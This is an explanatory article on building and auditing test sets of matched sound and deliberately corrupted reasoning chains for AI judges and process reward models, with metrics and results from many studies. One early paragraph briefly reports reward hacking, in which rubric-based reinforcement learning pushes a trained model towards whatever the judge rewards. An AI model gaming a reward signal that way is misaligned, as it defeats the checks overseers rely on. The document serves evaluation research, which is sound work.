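# Testing AI judges with matched good and corrupted reasoning chains: how the test sets are built and audited

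## What is a matched pair of reasoning chains, and why test a judge with it?

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because no simple program can mark an essay or a long argument. Some judges assess only the final answer, while others assess the reasoning chain, the written steps that lead from a question to an answer. A matched pair tests how well a judge assesses reasoning. It consists of a good chain, which someone has checked and believes to be sound, and a corrupted chain, which is the same text with a deliberate edit intended to make it worse. The edit is, as far as possible, the only difference between the two, so if the judge's verdict changes, the edit is probably the cause.

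### Judges and what they read

Lee and Hockenmaier's (2025) survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divides a worked solution into the query (everything the model receives), the reasoning and the answer. Most scoring methods then split the reasoning into steps. By convention, a step is usually a sentence or the text between two blank lines. Models lay out their work differently, so the same reasoning can count as one step from one model and three from another.

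A general-purpose language model can act as a judge given only instructions. It can pass or fail a whole chain, point to the first faulty step, or assess one step given the steps before it. A process reward model is a judge trained to score each step, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number. An outcome reward model scores only the final answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shift towards scoring steps to the growing length of reasoning tasks, because a single mark at the end of a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong. The mark can also mislead, since bad steps sometimes lead to a right answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) calls this the most critical case.

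Benchmark scoring is the most familiar use of judges. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes them as the default way to evaluate open-ended writing. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), which tests whether models can ignore stray instructions buried in a reference text, uses a typical setup. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, marks each item of a rubric (a written list of requirements) as pass or fail. A response passes only if it satisfies every item, so one mistaken "fail" makes the whole response fail.

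Judges also affect what other models learn. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) generated 4,413 records of AI agents at work, had a judge check them, and kept the 2,871 that passed as training examples. A second model agreed with the judge on 91% of a sample of 100, which is some evidence that the judge was accurate, though two models can miss the same errors. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses the judge's score directly as a training signal. The model in training predicts what an agent will observe next, a judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and that rating carries nine times the weight of a rule-based check.

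A judge's mistakes do the most damage in this last role, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judges given the rubric preferred the trained model to the model from before training, while judges without the rubric had the opposite preference. Using a stronger judge during training did not remove this discrepancy.

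### A pair in miniature

The following problem is an invented example. A teacher has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and 5 loose pencils. She gives 6 pencils away. How many does she have left?

| Part | Good chain | Corrupted chain |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 3 × 12 = 36, so the boxes hold 36 pencils. | 3 × 12 = 36, so the boxes hold 36 pencils. |
| Core | 36 + 5 = 41, so she starts with 41 pencils. | 36 + 5 = 41, so she starts with 41 pencils. |
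| Distractor | (nothing) | Twelve pencils can lie in 3 rows of 4. |
| Core | 41 − 6 = 35, so she has 35 pencils left. | 41 − 6 = 35, so she has 35 pencils left. |

The three calculations are the retained core, which is the set of steps that the answer needs, worded identically in both chains. The sentence about rows is a distractor, which is inserted content that the answer does not need. This distractor is true but irrelevant. Others repeat an earlier step or mislead the reader about how to proceed.

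Whether the judge should mark the corrupted chain down depends on the question it has to answer. If the question is whether every step is correct, the right verdict is "yes" for both chains, and the insertion is a label-preserving edit. If the question is whether every step helps to reach the answer, the right verdict changes from "yes" to "no", and the same insertion is a label-changing edit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) build this dependence into their definitions in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They also point out that the size of an edit doesn't show whether it changes the label, since two words can reverse the correct verdict while a rewritten paragraph can leave it the same. For example, changing 41 to 42 in the second pencil step alters only one digit but makes the step false.

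### Accuracy, and the two halves of robustness

A judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs is the share of its verdicts that match the accepted labels, on texts as models happened to write them. This number is useful, but it can hide a judge's weakness on a particular kind of error, such as omissions. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven judges on items that at least one of them had misjudged. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had the best overall accuracy, at 89.7%, but scored 59.2% on the items where the flawed answer left out a needed qualification.

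Robustness concerns what happens to the verdict when the text changes, and it has two halves. The verdict should stay put when nothing relevant changes, and it should move when something relevant does. Chen and colleagues give each half a number. Write $J(x)$ for the judge's verdict on a text $x$, and $Tx$ for the text after an edit $T$. Then

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \text{ over label-preserving edits,}$$

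$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \text{ over label-changing edits.}$$

Neither number means much alone. A judge that approves everything has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1. Both judges are useless, but averaging $S$ and $R$ would give each a score of 0.5, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting both numbers.

They then tested seven judges on whether claims in scientific writing go further than their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct answer. The judges averaged 0.945 on $S$ and 0.319 on $R$, so they left the verdict unchanged after roughly two thirds of the edits that should have changed it. The high $S$ is partly a result of the experimental setup, because the experimenters asked each judge for a graded score and chose a cut-off that kept $S$ at 0.90 or above. The 0.319 is the sensitivity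 measured under that requirement. Most of the judges were also small, cheap models, and the items were claims rather than chains of reasoning. We should not expect the same 0.319 from a strong judge of arithmetic, but the case for measuring both $S$ and $R$ does not depend on the exact figure.

A judge's verdicts may also change when an edit is harmless. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, tested four judges with both harmful and harmless edits. Some edits made a response violate the rubric while keeping its topic and structure, and others changed only the layout, wording or length. On a benchmark of student essays and another of harmful requests, the judges did worst when only the layout had changed. Chen and colleagues found almost the reverse, with format changes altering just 2.9% of verdicts.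 The RAND tests used only ten source items for each of those two benchmarks, and the essays required an exact score from 1 to 6, so the conflict may be due more to small samples and a more demanding scale than to any fundamental property of judges.

As defined, $S$ and $R$ compare the judge's verdicts with each other, not with the correct verdicts. A judge that wrongly finds an arithmetic error in both pencil chains therefore counts as perfectly steady. Li and colleagues fix this for label-preserving edits by giving credit only when both verdicts are correct.

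For label-changing edits, the tester also has to count false alarms, meaning good chains that the judge flags as faulty. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had marked every step correct, and had a language model replace one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 94.7% of the replaced steps, the most of the three judges they tried, so a test set of only corrupted chains would have ranked it first. But it also flagged 29.6% of the original, correct steps. OpenAI's o4-mini flagged 92.0% of the replaced steps and only 10.4% of the correct ones, which makes it clearly the better judge for most purposes.

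### Why not just collect good and bad answers?

Right and wrong answers that models have already written differ in many ways besides correctness, so they test a judge less reliably than matched pairs, though they take far less work to collect. Suppose the right answer to the pencil problem is three lines long, and the wrong one, from a different model, fills a page and uses headings. A judge that favors short answers would pick the right one without checking any arithmetic.

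Chen and colleagues tested how often simple predictors could guess which of two responses a benchmark labels as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and patterns of characters. On four public benchmarks, the predictors were right between 55% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. One of the four, RewardBench, included a control meant to stop judges from scoring well by favouring long responses, but always choosing the shorter response is correct on 59.7% of the released pairs. The highest figure, 67%, comes from a benchmark labelled by human votes and is harder to interpret. People may really prefer responses of a certain length, in which case a judge that shares their preference is not really exploiting a flaw in the benchmark. This distinction hardly matters for a test of reasoning, because a judge that relies on length is not assessing the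 reasoning in either case.

Training can make the problem worse. In *RightDiff*, a paper on building better judges, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate material differences between two responses, which bear on facts, reasoning or explicit instructions, from immaterial ones such as length and decorative formatting. They worry that a judge rewarded only for picking the preferred response will learn to rely on the immaterial differences, then produce respectable-sounding criteria to justify its choice.

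*JudgeBench* (2024) was an early attempt to remove stylistic differences between paired responses. It contains 350 response pairs on hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues avoided pairing answers from different models because a weaker model's errors may be too easy to spot, a judge may go by style, and judges tend to favour text from their own model. Instead, they had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts counted as errors.

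GPT-4o as a judge scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a more elaborate one. Tan and colleagues compare this to random guessing, which is a little harsh, because a judge that chose at random each time would score only 25% under the swap rule. To score 50%, it would have to pick a response at random and keep that choice when the order was swapped. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model built to reason at length before answering, reached 80.9%, so the difficulty was partly due to the limits of the models available at the time. Using a single source model also had a drawback, since the questions were by design ones that this model found hard. When the team built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model scored 44.8% as a judge, compared with 64.3% on the pairs built from GPT-4o's answers.

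The two responses in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model, but they are separate attempts at a problem, so they can differ in approach, length and where they go wrong. Their labels also depend on the final answer, so a response labeled correct may contain a bad step. To know which difference changed the judge's verdict, a tester has to create one chain by editing the other. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering measurement. They find that the effects of style and length can be separated out only when the planted error is the sole difference between the two texts, and that even then these effects need their own controls.

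Close matching creates a new shortcut. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, which tests judges on long conversations, object that if an injected error is the only difference, a judge that sees both texts can look for the line that differs instead of assessing quality. They therefore generate the two conversations separately, from the same documents and with the same kind of awkward question from the user, and plant a flaw in one. This gives up word-for-word matching. For reasoning chains, Mittal and Arike took an easier approach and showed the judge one chain at a time. The judge then has no second text to compare and has to find the fault by reading.

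### The stages of building a set

Published datasets differ in the details and some skip a stage, but the full sequence runs as follows.

1. Choose good chains. Someone has to confirm that 36, 41 and 35 are right before anyone edits the pencil solution. Mittal and Arike could draw on existing human labels for every step.
2. Fix the core, by marking the steps that the answer depends on.
3. Edit the chain according to a generation rubric, the written rules for what each member of a pair must and must not contain. For the pencil pair, a rule might require the added sentence to be true and to leave the three calculations alone.
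4. Check by program. A few lines of code can confirm that the core survives unchanged, and a second model can look for faults that code cannot detect. Tang and colleagues use a model to check that the planted flaw appears in the intended turn of the conversation and nowhere else.
5. Audit by people. In a conformity audit, human graders check whether sampled items obey the generation rubric. The amount of repair varies a good deal: when Dev and colleagues reviewed their own edits, they accepted those for three benchmarks as they stood, but for a fourth they had to alter 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that a model was supposed to have made worse.
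6. Score the judges on the good chains as well as the corrupted ones, and count missed faults separately from false alarms.

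## Where do the good chains come from, and what counts as their core?

If a supposedly good chain contains a wrong step, a judge that correctly flags the step is scored as raising a false alarm. Testers therefore need a reliable supply of sound chains before they create the corrupted versions.

### Human labels, published solutions and model-written chains

Several test sets start from PRM800K, a public collection of 800,000 human labels on the individual steps of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. Annotators gave a step +1 if it was correct and advanced the solution, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it was incorrect. For C²-Faith, Mittal and Arike kept only chains of at least five steps in which every step had a +1. This left 450 chains to edit, with a median of 13 steps and a range of 8 to 30. This rule is stricter than requiring no errors, because a single neutral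 step excludes the whole chain. The chains that remain should therefore contain little filler, which helps when inserting distractors. *PRMBench* (2025), a test set for process reward models, also draws on completely correct PRM800K solutions and drops the low-quality ones.

Human labels can still be wrong. When Mittal and Arike asked three judges to look for a faulty step in the unedited chains, the judges flagged 40% to 55% of them. Most of these flags are probably false alarms, but only a second human reading could show how many are real errors that the annotators missed.

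Some benchmarks come with written solutions. GSM8K, for instance, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems with solutions in plain language, and Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, derived a test set of 7,473 samples from it. They warn that a reference solution isn't necessarily the most efficient one, and that people often disagree about which steps are necessary. They therefore claim only that the edited chain is less efficient than the original, however efficient the original was. That is enough for comparing two chains, but not for testing whether a judge can tell if a single chain contains an unneeded step.

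Model-written chains are the easiest to produce, and a tester can get them for any subject. *EST-PRM* (2026), for example, starts from 5,000 chains by a Llama 3 model, five for each of 1,000 problems. It is harder to know which chains are sound, and a correct final answer is weak evidence. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained tiny models on synthetic grade-school problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid chain. More than half of those chains had no fault in form or arithmetic, and the program found the error only by comparing the chain with the problem. The hardest problems were longer than any in the models' training, and at the longest length they had trained on, the share was 0.5%. The 31.6% is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a large current model, but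 a filter that checks only final answers will let some bad chains through.

Some test sets check their source chains more strictly. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers read all 800 model-written chains before editing any, and *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) puts its source chains through two rounds of verification. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start with a chain in symbolic logic that a program has verified, then translate it into ordinary language. This gives the strongest guarantee, provided that the translation is accurate and the subject can be put into symbols.

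### The core as a graph

To find out which steps the answer depends on, draw the chain as a graph in which each step points to the earlier steps it uses. Then start at the answer and follow the arrows backwards through the chain. The steps along the way make up the core, and all other steps are off-path. In symbols, let $U(s)$ be the set of steps that $s$ uses directly, and let $y$ be the answer. The core $K$ is the smallest set for which

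$$U(y) \subseteq K \quad \text{and} \quad U(s) \subseteq K \text{ for every } s \in K.$$

The corrupted pencil chain has this graph:

| Step | Points to | In the core? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 12 = 36 | the problem only | yes, because step 2 uses it |
| 2. 36 + 5 = 41 | step 1 | yes, because step 4 uses it |
| 3. Twelve pencils can lie in 3 rows of 4. | the problem only | no |
| 4. 41 − 6 = 35 | step 2 | yes, because it gives the answer |

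The direction of the arrows matters. If step 3 were "41 is an odd number", it would point to step 2, but nothing would point to step 3, so it would still be off-path.

The definition depends on what "uses" means. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) count a new step as using a set of earlier steps if it follows from those steps and the problem, and every step in the set is needed. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) gives a model a more practical instruction, that a step depends on another if it takes the other's conclusion as a premise.

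Models can draw these graphs fairly consistently. Liu and colleagues gave the same mathematical solutions to three different models and compared the arrows. On a scale where 1 means identical arrows, each pair of models scored between 0.92 and 0.95, though the models could share a misreading. They also found off-path material in ordinary solutions. It made up about 9% of one small Qwen model's text on a standard mathematics benchmark, so a good chain can contain more than its core.

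### Starting from the graph

Synthetic problems don't require reconstructing the graph, because the program that writes each problem starts from it. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds the benchmark GSM-DC this way. Its program generates a graph of quantities, fixes the path that leads to the one in the question, and uses quantities outside that path as distractors. Distractors may depend on quantities in the solution, but not the reverse. The program then uses templates to turn the graph into sentences and shuffles the sentences.

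In one GSM-DC problem, an arts campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, a science park has one more Zion Market than that, and the campus has four times as many meat markets as the park has Zion Markets. The question asks for the number of meat markets. Another sentence defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of all three quantities. The answer doesn't need this sum, though computing it looks like the natural next step.

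GSM-DC puts its distractors in the problem and leaves the reference solution clean, so it tests how well models solve problems, not how well they judge solutions. On five-step problems, the share of Grok-3-Beta's chains with every equation correct fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen. A tester of judges can adapt the construction by writing the seafood calculation into the chain itself, which gives the chain a step that is clearly off-path. The tester can also use the benchmark's path check, which passes a chain only if it introduces no extraneous quantity and includes every required dependency.

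Puduppully and colleagues use a related generator, iGSM, to count unneeded quantities in a chain. In their running example, the task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has. The answer depends on five quantities, but the problem also states the number of walruses in an estuary, which is not needed. A program lists the quantities a chain defines and counts those the answer doesn't depend on. On problems with 15 operations, models trained only on minimal chains included nothing unneeded 99.9% of the time. Models trained on chains that computed every quantity in the problem included 2.45 unneeded ones on average. 40% of their chains had none, mostly because 38% of the problems contained no unneeded quantity to include.

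The same team then changed the question in each problem and kept the rest of the text. Among correctly answered problems with 20 operations, the share of chains with something unneeded rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of the extra quantities were steps towards answering the old question. A chain's core therefore depends on the question being asked. If the pencil problem asked how many pencils the teacher started with, the subtraction step would no longer be part of the core, even if its wording stayed the same.

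### Skeletons written by people

People can write the core by hand for problems that no program generated. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this for 150 mathematics problems in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*. Each problem comes with a minimal skeleton, a list of intermediate assertions that are necessary for the answer and together sufficient to derive it. The skeletons have 2 to 10 assertions, with a mean of 4.65. A model's chain may be much longer and use different words, as long as it makes each assertion.

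A graph describes the steps in a particular chain, while a skeleton lists what any chain for that problem ought to contain. A skeleton can therefore expose a missing step, but it takes expert labour to produce and is somewhat biased towards the solution the expert had in mind.

### Where the definition strains

Suppose the pencil chain continues: "Or take the 6 pencils from the boxes first: 36 − 6 = 30, and 30 + 5 = 35." The answer now has two complete supports, which share only the multiplication. Liu and colleagues choose one minimal support when there are several. *CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) searches the possible routes from shortest to longest and stops once a model confirms that the answer follows from one. The annotation rules in *ATTNPO* (2026) count a second method as redundant if the chain has already reached the correct answer. Any of these conventions works for a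 matched pair, as long as the tester writes it into the generation rubric.

Deleting steps to test whether they are needed is a less reliable way to find the core. A prompt in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tells a model to drop any step whose removal leaves correctness unaffected. If a tester applied that rule separately to each step of the two-route chain, every step except the multiplication would look unnecessary, because the other route would remain intact. Deleting steps in sequence and retesting the shortened chain each time avoids this, but the core then depends on the order of deletion.

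Alternative routes may also be a problem for skeletons. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues measured how well a judge's scores agreed with human scores, corrected for chance. Agreement was 0.436 when the judge had the skeleton and 0.608 when it had only the correct final answer. They suspect that the skeleton made the judge too harsh on valid routes that depart from it. This is plausible, but they told the human graders to give up to seven of ten points for covering the skeleton's steps, which should have made the humans harsh on the same routes.

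Verification steps are harder to classify. "Check: 35 + 6 = 41" is sensible, but no later step uses it, so it is off-path. *ATTNPO* labels such a check redundant when the reasoning was already correct, and *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) leaves verification branches out of its graphs. Li, Shi and colleagues bypass a check that only confirms an earlier step, but when a check finds a mistake, they bypass the mistaken reasoning as well. However, one of the human-written skeletons, for a number puzzle, lists verification of the final expression as a required step. These positions conflict because "necessary" can mean necessary to derive the answer or necessary to be confident in it. It is safer to leave a check in both members of a pair and not to use checks as distractors, unless the rubric explicitly requires the judge to penalise them.

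A chain can also leave out a step it relies on. If it opens with "36 + 5 = 41", the multiplication has no node in the graph, and the core shrinks to two steps even though the reasoning still depends on 3 × 12. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* handles implied links by asking the model for a confidence between 0 and 1 and discarding links that score below 0.3. This helps when the earlier step is written and only the link is unstated, but it can't recover a missing step.

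Deletion is also misleading here, because a capable model will do the missing multiplication itself. When Liu and colleagues removed all off-path steps and had models regenerate the answers, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. That is decent evidence that the removed steps were unnecessary, but the test could not establish that any of the remaining steps was needed. For matched pairs, the simplest remedy is to choose source chains with the calculations written out.

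### What it means to retain the core

In the strictest sense of "retained", the core steps have the same words in both chains. A program can verify this by comparing strings, and Mittal and Arike follow this standard for every step they don't edit. But the same words can mean something different in a new context. If the last pencil step read "Subtract 6 from this number", "this number" would be 41 in the good chain. Inserting a remark about 12 pencils just before that step would make the phrase seem to refer to 12. The string comparison would still pass, even though the insertion had broken the core.

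A looser standard requires the same propositions but not the same wording, so "The boxes hold 36 pencils" and "there are 36 pencils in the boxes" count as the same step. This suits edits that rewrite a chain, but a person or a second model has to decide whether two sentences assert the same thing, and either can get it wrong.

The tester can also require the same dependencies by drawing both graphs and comparing the arrows between core steps. This would catch the ambiguous "this number". In iGSM, a program does this exactly, and it rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity has the right value. In free text, a model has to draw the arrows. Two models disagree slightly about the same text, so one changed arrow may be noise, and a person should check the pair before discarding it. Matching arrows also don't guarantee a matching calculation. The iGSM check ignores which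 operation combines two quantities, so by that standard "41 + 6 = 47" would pass as a retained version of "41 − 6 = 35".

For a pair made by insertion, the tester can require the original sentences to keep the same wording, then compare the arrows to check that the new sentence hasn't changed what the original ones refer to. Paraphrasing changes the wording, so for those pairs the tester has to compare the propositions as well as the arrows.

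## How is distractor content inserted around a retained core, and does it make the chain worse?

A tester inserts a distractor by adding one or more sentences before, between or after the core steps, without changing the steps themselves. The answer still follows from the core. Whether the longer chain is worse depends on what the added text contains and what the judge has to grade.

### Three distractors, three rubrics

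In the pencil problem, the good chain calculates 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 + 5 = 41, then 41 − 6 = 35. Each sentence below could go just before the subtraction. The last three columns give the correct verdict on the resulting chain under three rubrics.

| Inserted sentence | Kind | Is every step valid? | Does every step help? | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | good chain | yes | yes | yes |
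| Twelve pencils can lie in 3 rows of 4. | irrelevant | yes | no | yes |
| So she has 41 pencils before giving any away. | redundant | yes | no | yes |
| An opened box no longer counts, so she has 29 pencils. | misleading | no | no | yes |

The misleading sentence is false, but the next step ignores it and subtracts 6 from 41 as before. If the last step used the 29, the answer would become 23 and the core would no longer be intact.

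A judge that grades only the answer should pass all four chains, so for that judge the pairs test only whether its verdict stays the same. A judge of validity should object to the misleading sentence and accept the other two. A judge of relevance or concision should object to all three. The tester therefore has to set the judge's rubric before labeling any chain "corrupted". If all three chains with an added sentence get that label, a perfect judge of validity will be marked wrong on two of them.

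An example from *PRMBench* shows how easily the rubrics get mixed up. The problem asks for a product of four terms containing cosines, and the chain correctly reduces it to a product of squared sines. Then comes a detour that applies the formula for a *sum* of sines and gets a wrong value for that sum. The chain drops the detour and gives the correct answer, 1/8. The benchmark labels every step of the detour as an error, including the step that merely states the formula, although the formula is a true identity. One of Google's Gemini 2.0 models gave that step full marks. This counts against it on the benchmark, but it is what a judge of validity should do. (The model also gave full marks to the step where the sum comes out wrong, which no reading of the rubric excuses.)

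### How published datasets label unneeded steps

Datasets disagree on whether redundant content makes a chain worse. *PRMBench* counts redundancy as an error. If A leads to B, the chain A → C → B is faulty whenever C could be removed without affecting the solution. *EST-PRM* treats inserting a restatement as an edit that leaves the label unchanged. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects besides mathematics, has a grade of "OK", between "GOOD" and "BAD", for steps that are correct but add little, such as a restatement or a "Good job!". There is more reason to be strict in medicine. *MedPRMBench* (2026) holds that a process reward model should give low scores to steps such as ordering an abdominal MRI for a clear-cut case of appendicitis.

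A model can therefore fail one test by doing what another requires. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model from Alibaba, flagged only 3.5% of the steps that *PRMBench* labels redundant. In the dataset that Lee and Yu built from grade-school problems, it kept 96.8% of duplicated steps and 97.5% of irrelevant ones, slightly higher rates than for the original steps. Lee and Yu call this a blind spot, which is right if the judge is supposed to reward concision. But the inserted steps were meant to be true, so a judge of validity should keep them.

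Telling a judge to look for redundancy helps, but it also leads the judge to flag steps that aren't redundant. Given instructions and two worked examples, GPT-4o flagged 70.4% of the redundant steps in *PRMBench* and about a third of the other steps in the same chains.

Irrelevant and redundant steps also need separate scores, because a judge can be good at catching one but not the other. ReasonEval-34B, an evaluator with its own redundancy score, kept 3.3% of the irrelevant steps in Lee and Yu's test but 77.8% of the duplicates.

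Some of this behaviour probably comes from training labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) included a neutral label in PRM800K so they could decide later whether to count ambiguous steps as positive or negative. According to *PRMBench*, the neutral steps are often redundant. A model trained with neutral steps counted as positive therefore learns to accept redundant steps.

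Definitions of a valid step differ. Suppose the sentence "The answer will be odd" comes right after the first pencil step. It is true, but nothing in the chain so far supports it. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a verifier on steps checked in the proof language Lean, marks the first step that lacks a justification, so it would count the sentence as an error. *ProcessBench*, an earlier benchmark with human labels, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, which it doesn't here. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference may explain most of its verifier's shortfall on *ProcessBench*, but does not test this. Over three training checkpoints, the number of times the verifier flagged a step before the benchmark's first error rose from 158 to 379. The increase is consistent with that explanation, but also with the verifier raising more false alarms.

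### What the generation rubric must settle

Once the judge's rubric is fixed, the tester can write the generation rubric, which must specify six things for an insertion. The right-hand column gives one workable set of rules for the pencil pair.

| Choice | Rule for the pencil pair |
|---|---|
| Kind | Irrelevant only; true, and easy for a grader to check |
| Number | One sentence |
| Length | No longer than the longest core step |
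| Position | Before one of the three calculations, chosen at random |
| Final answer | Must stay at 35 |
| Verbatim text | The problem, the three calculations and their order |

The rule for what kind of content to insert has to require more than irrelevance. Lee and Yu asked GPT-4o for sentences that are mathematically true, match the tone of the solution and contribute nothing to it, without altering any number or suggesting another route to the answer. One of their printed examples is still flawed. The original step works out that ten adults paid $80 for tickets. The inserted text speculates that they chose to spend their money on tickets rather than on food and drink, then suggests that the party could be a typical family group. Nothing in the step supports the first remark, and a party with ten adults is not a typical family. A judge of validity could reasonably flag either remark, and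 the test would count this as a false alarm. Restricting the insertions to plain facts, such as the rows of pencils, avoids the problem.

A distractor can also be too obvious. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) inserted a stock sentence about the Amazon rainforest into reasoning about unrelated questions, including one on the Korean demarcation line. A Qwen model quoted the sentence as evidence of tampering. The researchers also tried sentences that a model wrote for each problem, which were on topic but didn't follow from anything. These test a judge better because it can't find them by looking for a change of subject.

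For misleading insertions, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) provides a prompt that instructs a model to invent one theorem, lemma or definition that looks helpful but is completely false. That experiment interrupts a model partway through its own reasoning, so the model can use the false statement in later steps. In a matched pair, the later steps are already written, and the generation rubric should require that none of them relies on the falsehood. A tester should also remove the prompt's exception for steps of pure algebra, after which the prompt allows a wrong continuation of the algebra instead of a false statement. A reader could easily mistake such a line for a core step.

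The effect of distractors can grow with the number inserted. The best evidence comes from models that solve problems, not from judges. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) gave models worked examples containing inaccurate or irrelevant thoughts, then asked them to do arithmetic in base 9. One inaccurate thought per example cut accuracy from 46.4% to 34.8%, and six cut it to 6.2%. One irrelevant thought made little difference, but six cut accuracy to 25.3%. A comparison between kinds of distractor should therefore use the same number of each. Lee and Yu's dataset doesn't do this, since each duplication adds one step while the irrelevant insertions average 3.6 steps per chain. The difference is tolerable for their measure, which is applied to each step separately, but it would distort a comparison of scores for whole chains.

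Their construction also shows why the rubric should specify which text must stay verbatim. The program goes through the chains in order, assigns one of five kinds of inefficiency to each, and picks a step at random. For four of the kinds (a copy, a paraphrase, a circular check and an irrelevant remark), it inserts the new text and leaves the chosen step in place. For the other kind, it replaces the step with a series of tiny ones, such as "identify the number of adults". One in five chains therefore loses the original wording of a core step. These chains are still useful for studying verbosity, but they don't have content inserted around a retained core, and a string comparison would reject all of them.

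### Restatements and the average score

*EST-PRM*, a stress test for process reward models, provides the most detailed evidence on redundant insertions. It starts with 5,000 model-written chains and adds an error to the middle of half of them, so that the set contains both right and wrong solutions. Removing unreadable chains and edits that failed a human audit left 4,687 chains. Five process reward models scored each chain before and after editing.

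Two of the edits insert text. "Step inflation" adds template sentences that restate the progress so far, such as a statement that both *a* and *b* now have values. The other puts a confidence marker, such as "Clearly" or "By definition", at the start of each step. A third edit only reorders the steps. None of the edits may change the final answer. Most of the markers are empty, but in the printed example "By definition" wrongly presents the subtraction 5 − 1 = 4 as a definition.

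Inserting true restatements can raise a chain's score through arithmetic alone. Suppose a chain has $k$ steps with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, and the judge's score for the whole chain is their mean, $\bar r$. The tester inserts $m$ restatements whose mean reward is $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$. The rewards now add up to $k\bar r + m\bar r_{\text{ins}}$, spread over $k+m$ steps, so the change in score is

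$$\frac{k\bar r + m\bar r_{\text{ins}}}{k+m} - \bar r = \frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r\right).$$

The score goes up exactly when the restatements score higher on average than the original steps. This is easy to achieve because a restatement is usually one of the safest steps a chain can contain.

If the three pencil steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their mean is 0.7. Adding two restatements that score 0.95 each raises the chain's score by 2/5 × 0.25 = 0.10, to 0.80, even though the solution is no better. In a ten-step chain with the same mean, the two restatements would add only about 0.04. This fits the finding that restatements did more damage on grade-school problems, which have shorter chains.

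The derivation assumes that the original steps keep their rewards. In practice, a process reward model scores each step in the light of the text before it, so an insertion can change the rewards of later steps. If the mean reward of the original steps moves by $\delta$, the change in the chain's score becomes

$$\frac{m(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r) + k\delta}{k+m}.$$

If the two restatements led the judge to lower the three pencil rewards by 0.1 on average, the gain would shrink from 0.10 to 0.04. The simple formula is therefore exact only when $\delta$ is zero, and the experiment is needed to find out what real models do.

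*EST-PRM* reports a score-inflation rate, which is the share of chains whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value. The pencil chain above would count, because its score rises 14%, from 0.70 to 0.80. With only one restatement, its score would rise 9%, to 0.76, and it would not count. The table also shows the correlation between the scores and the correctness of the final answer.

| Process reward model | Correlation before editing | Change after restatements | Inflation rate, restatements | Inflation rate, confidence markers |
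|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | −0.089 | 47.6% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | −0.093 | 38.8% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | −0.128 | 22.4% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | −0.048 | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | +0.059 | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Restatements raised the scores of almost half the chains by more than 10% when Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the judge. RLHFlow-PRM looks the most robust, but its scores had so little to do with correctness to begin with that restatements could not make them much less informative. Math-Shepherd's mean score fell by 0.027, yet 22.4% of its chains still gained more than 10%, so the average change alone can hide large increases. When the researchers inserted neutral filler instead of restatements, Math-Shepherd's correlation fell by only 0.012, which suggests that added text alone does not produce the full effect.

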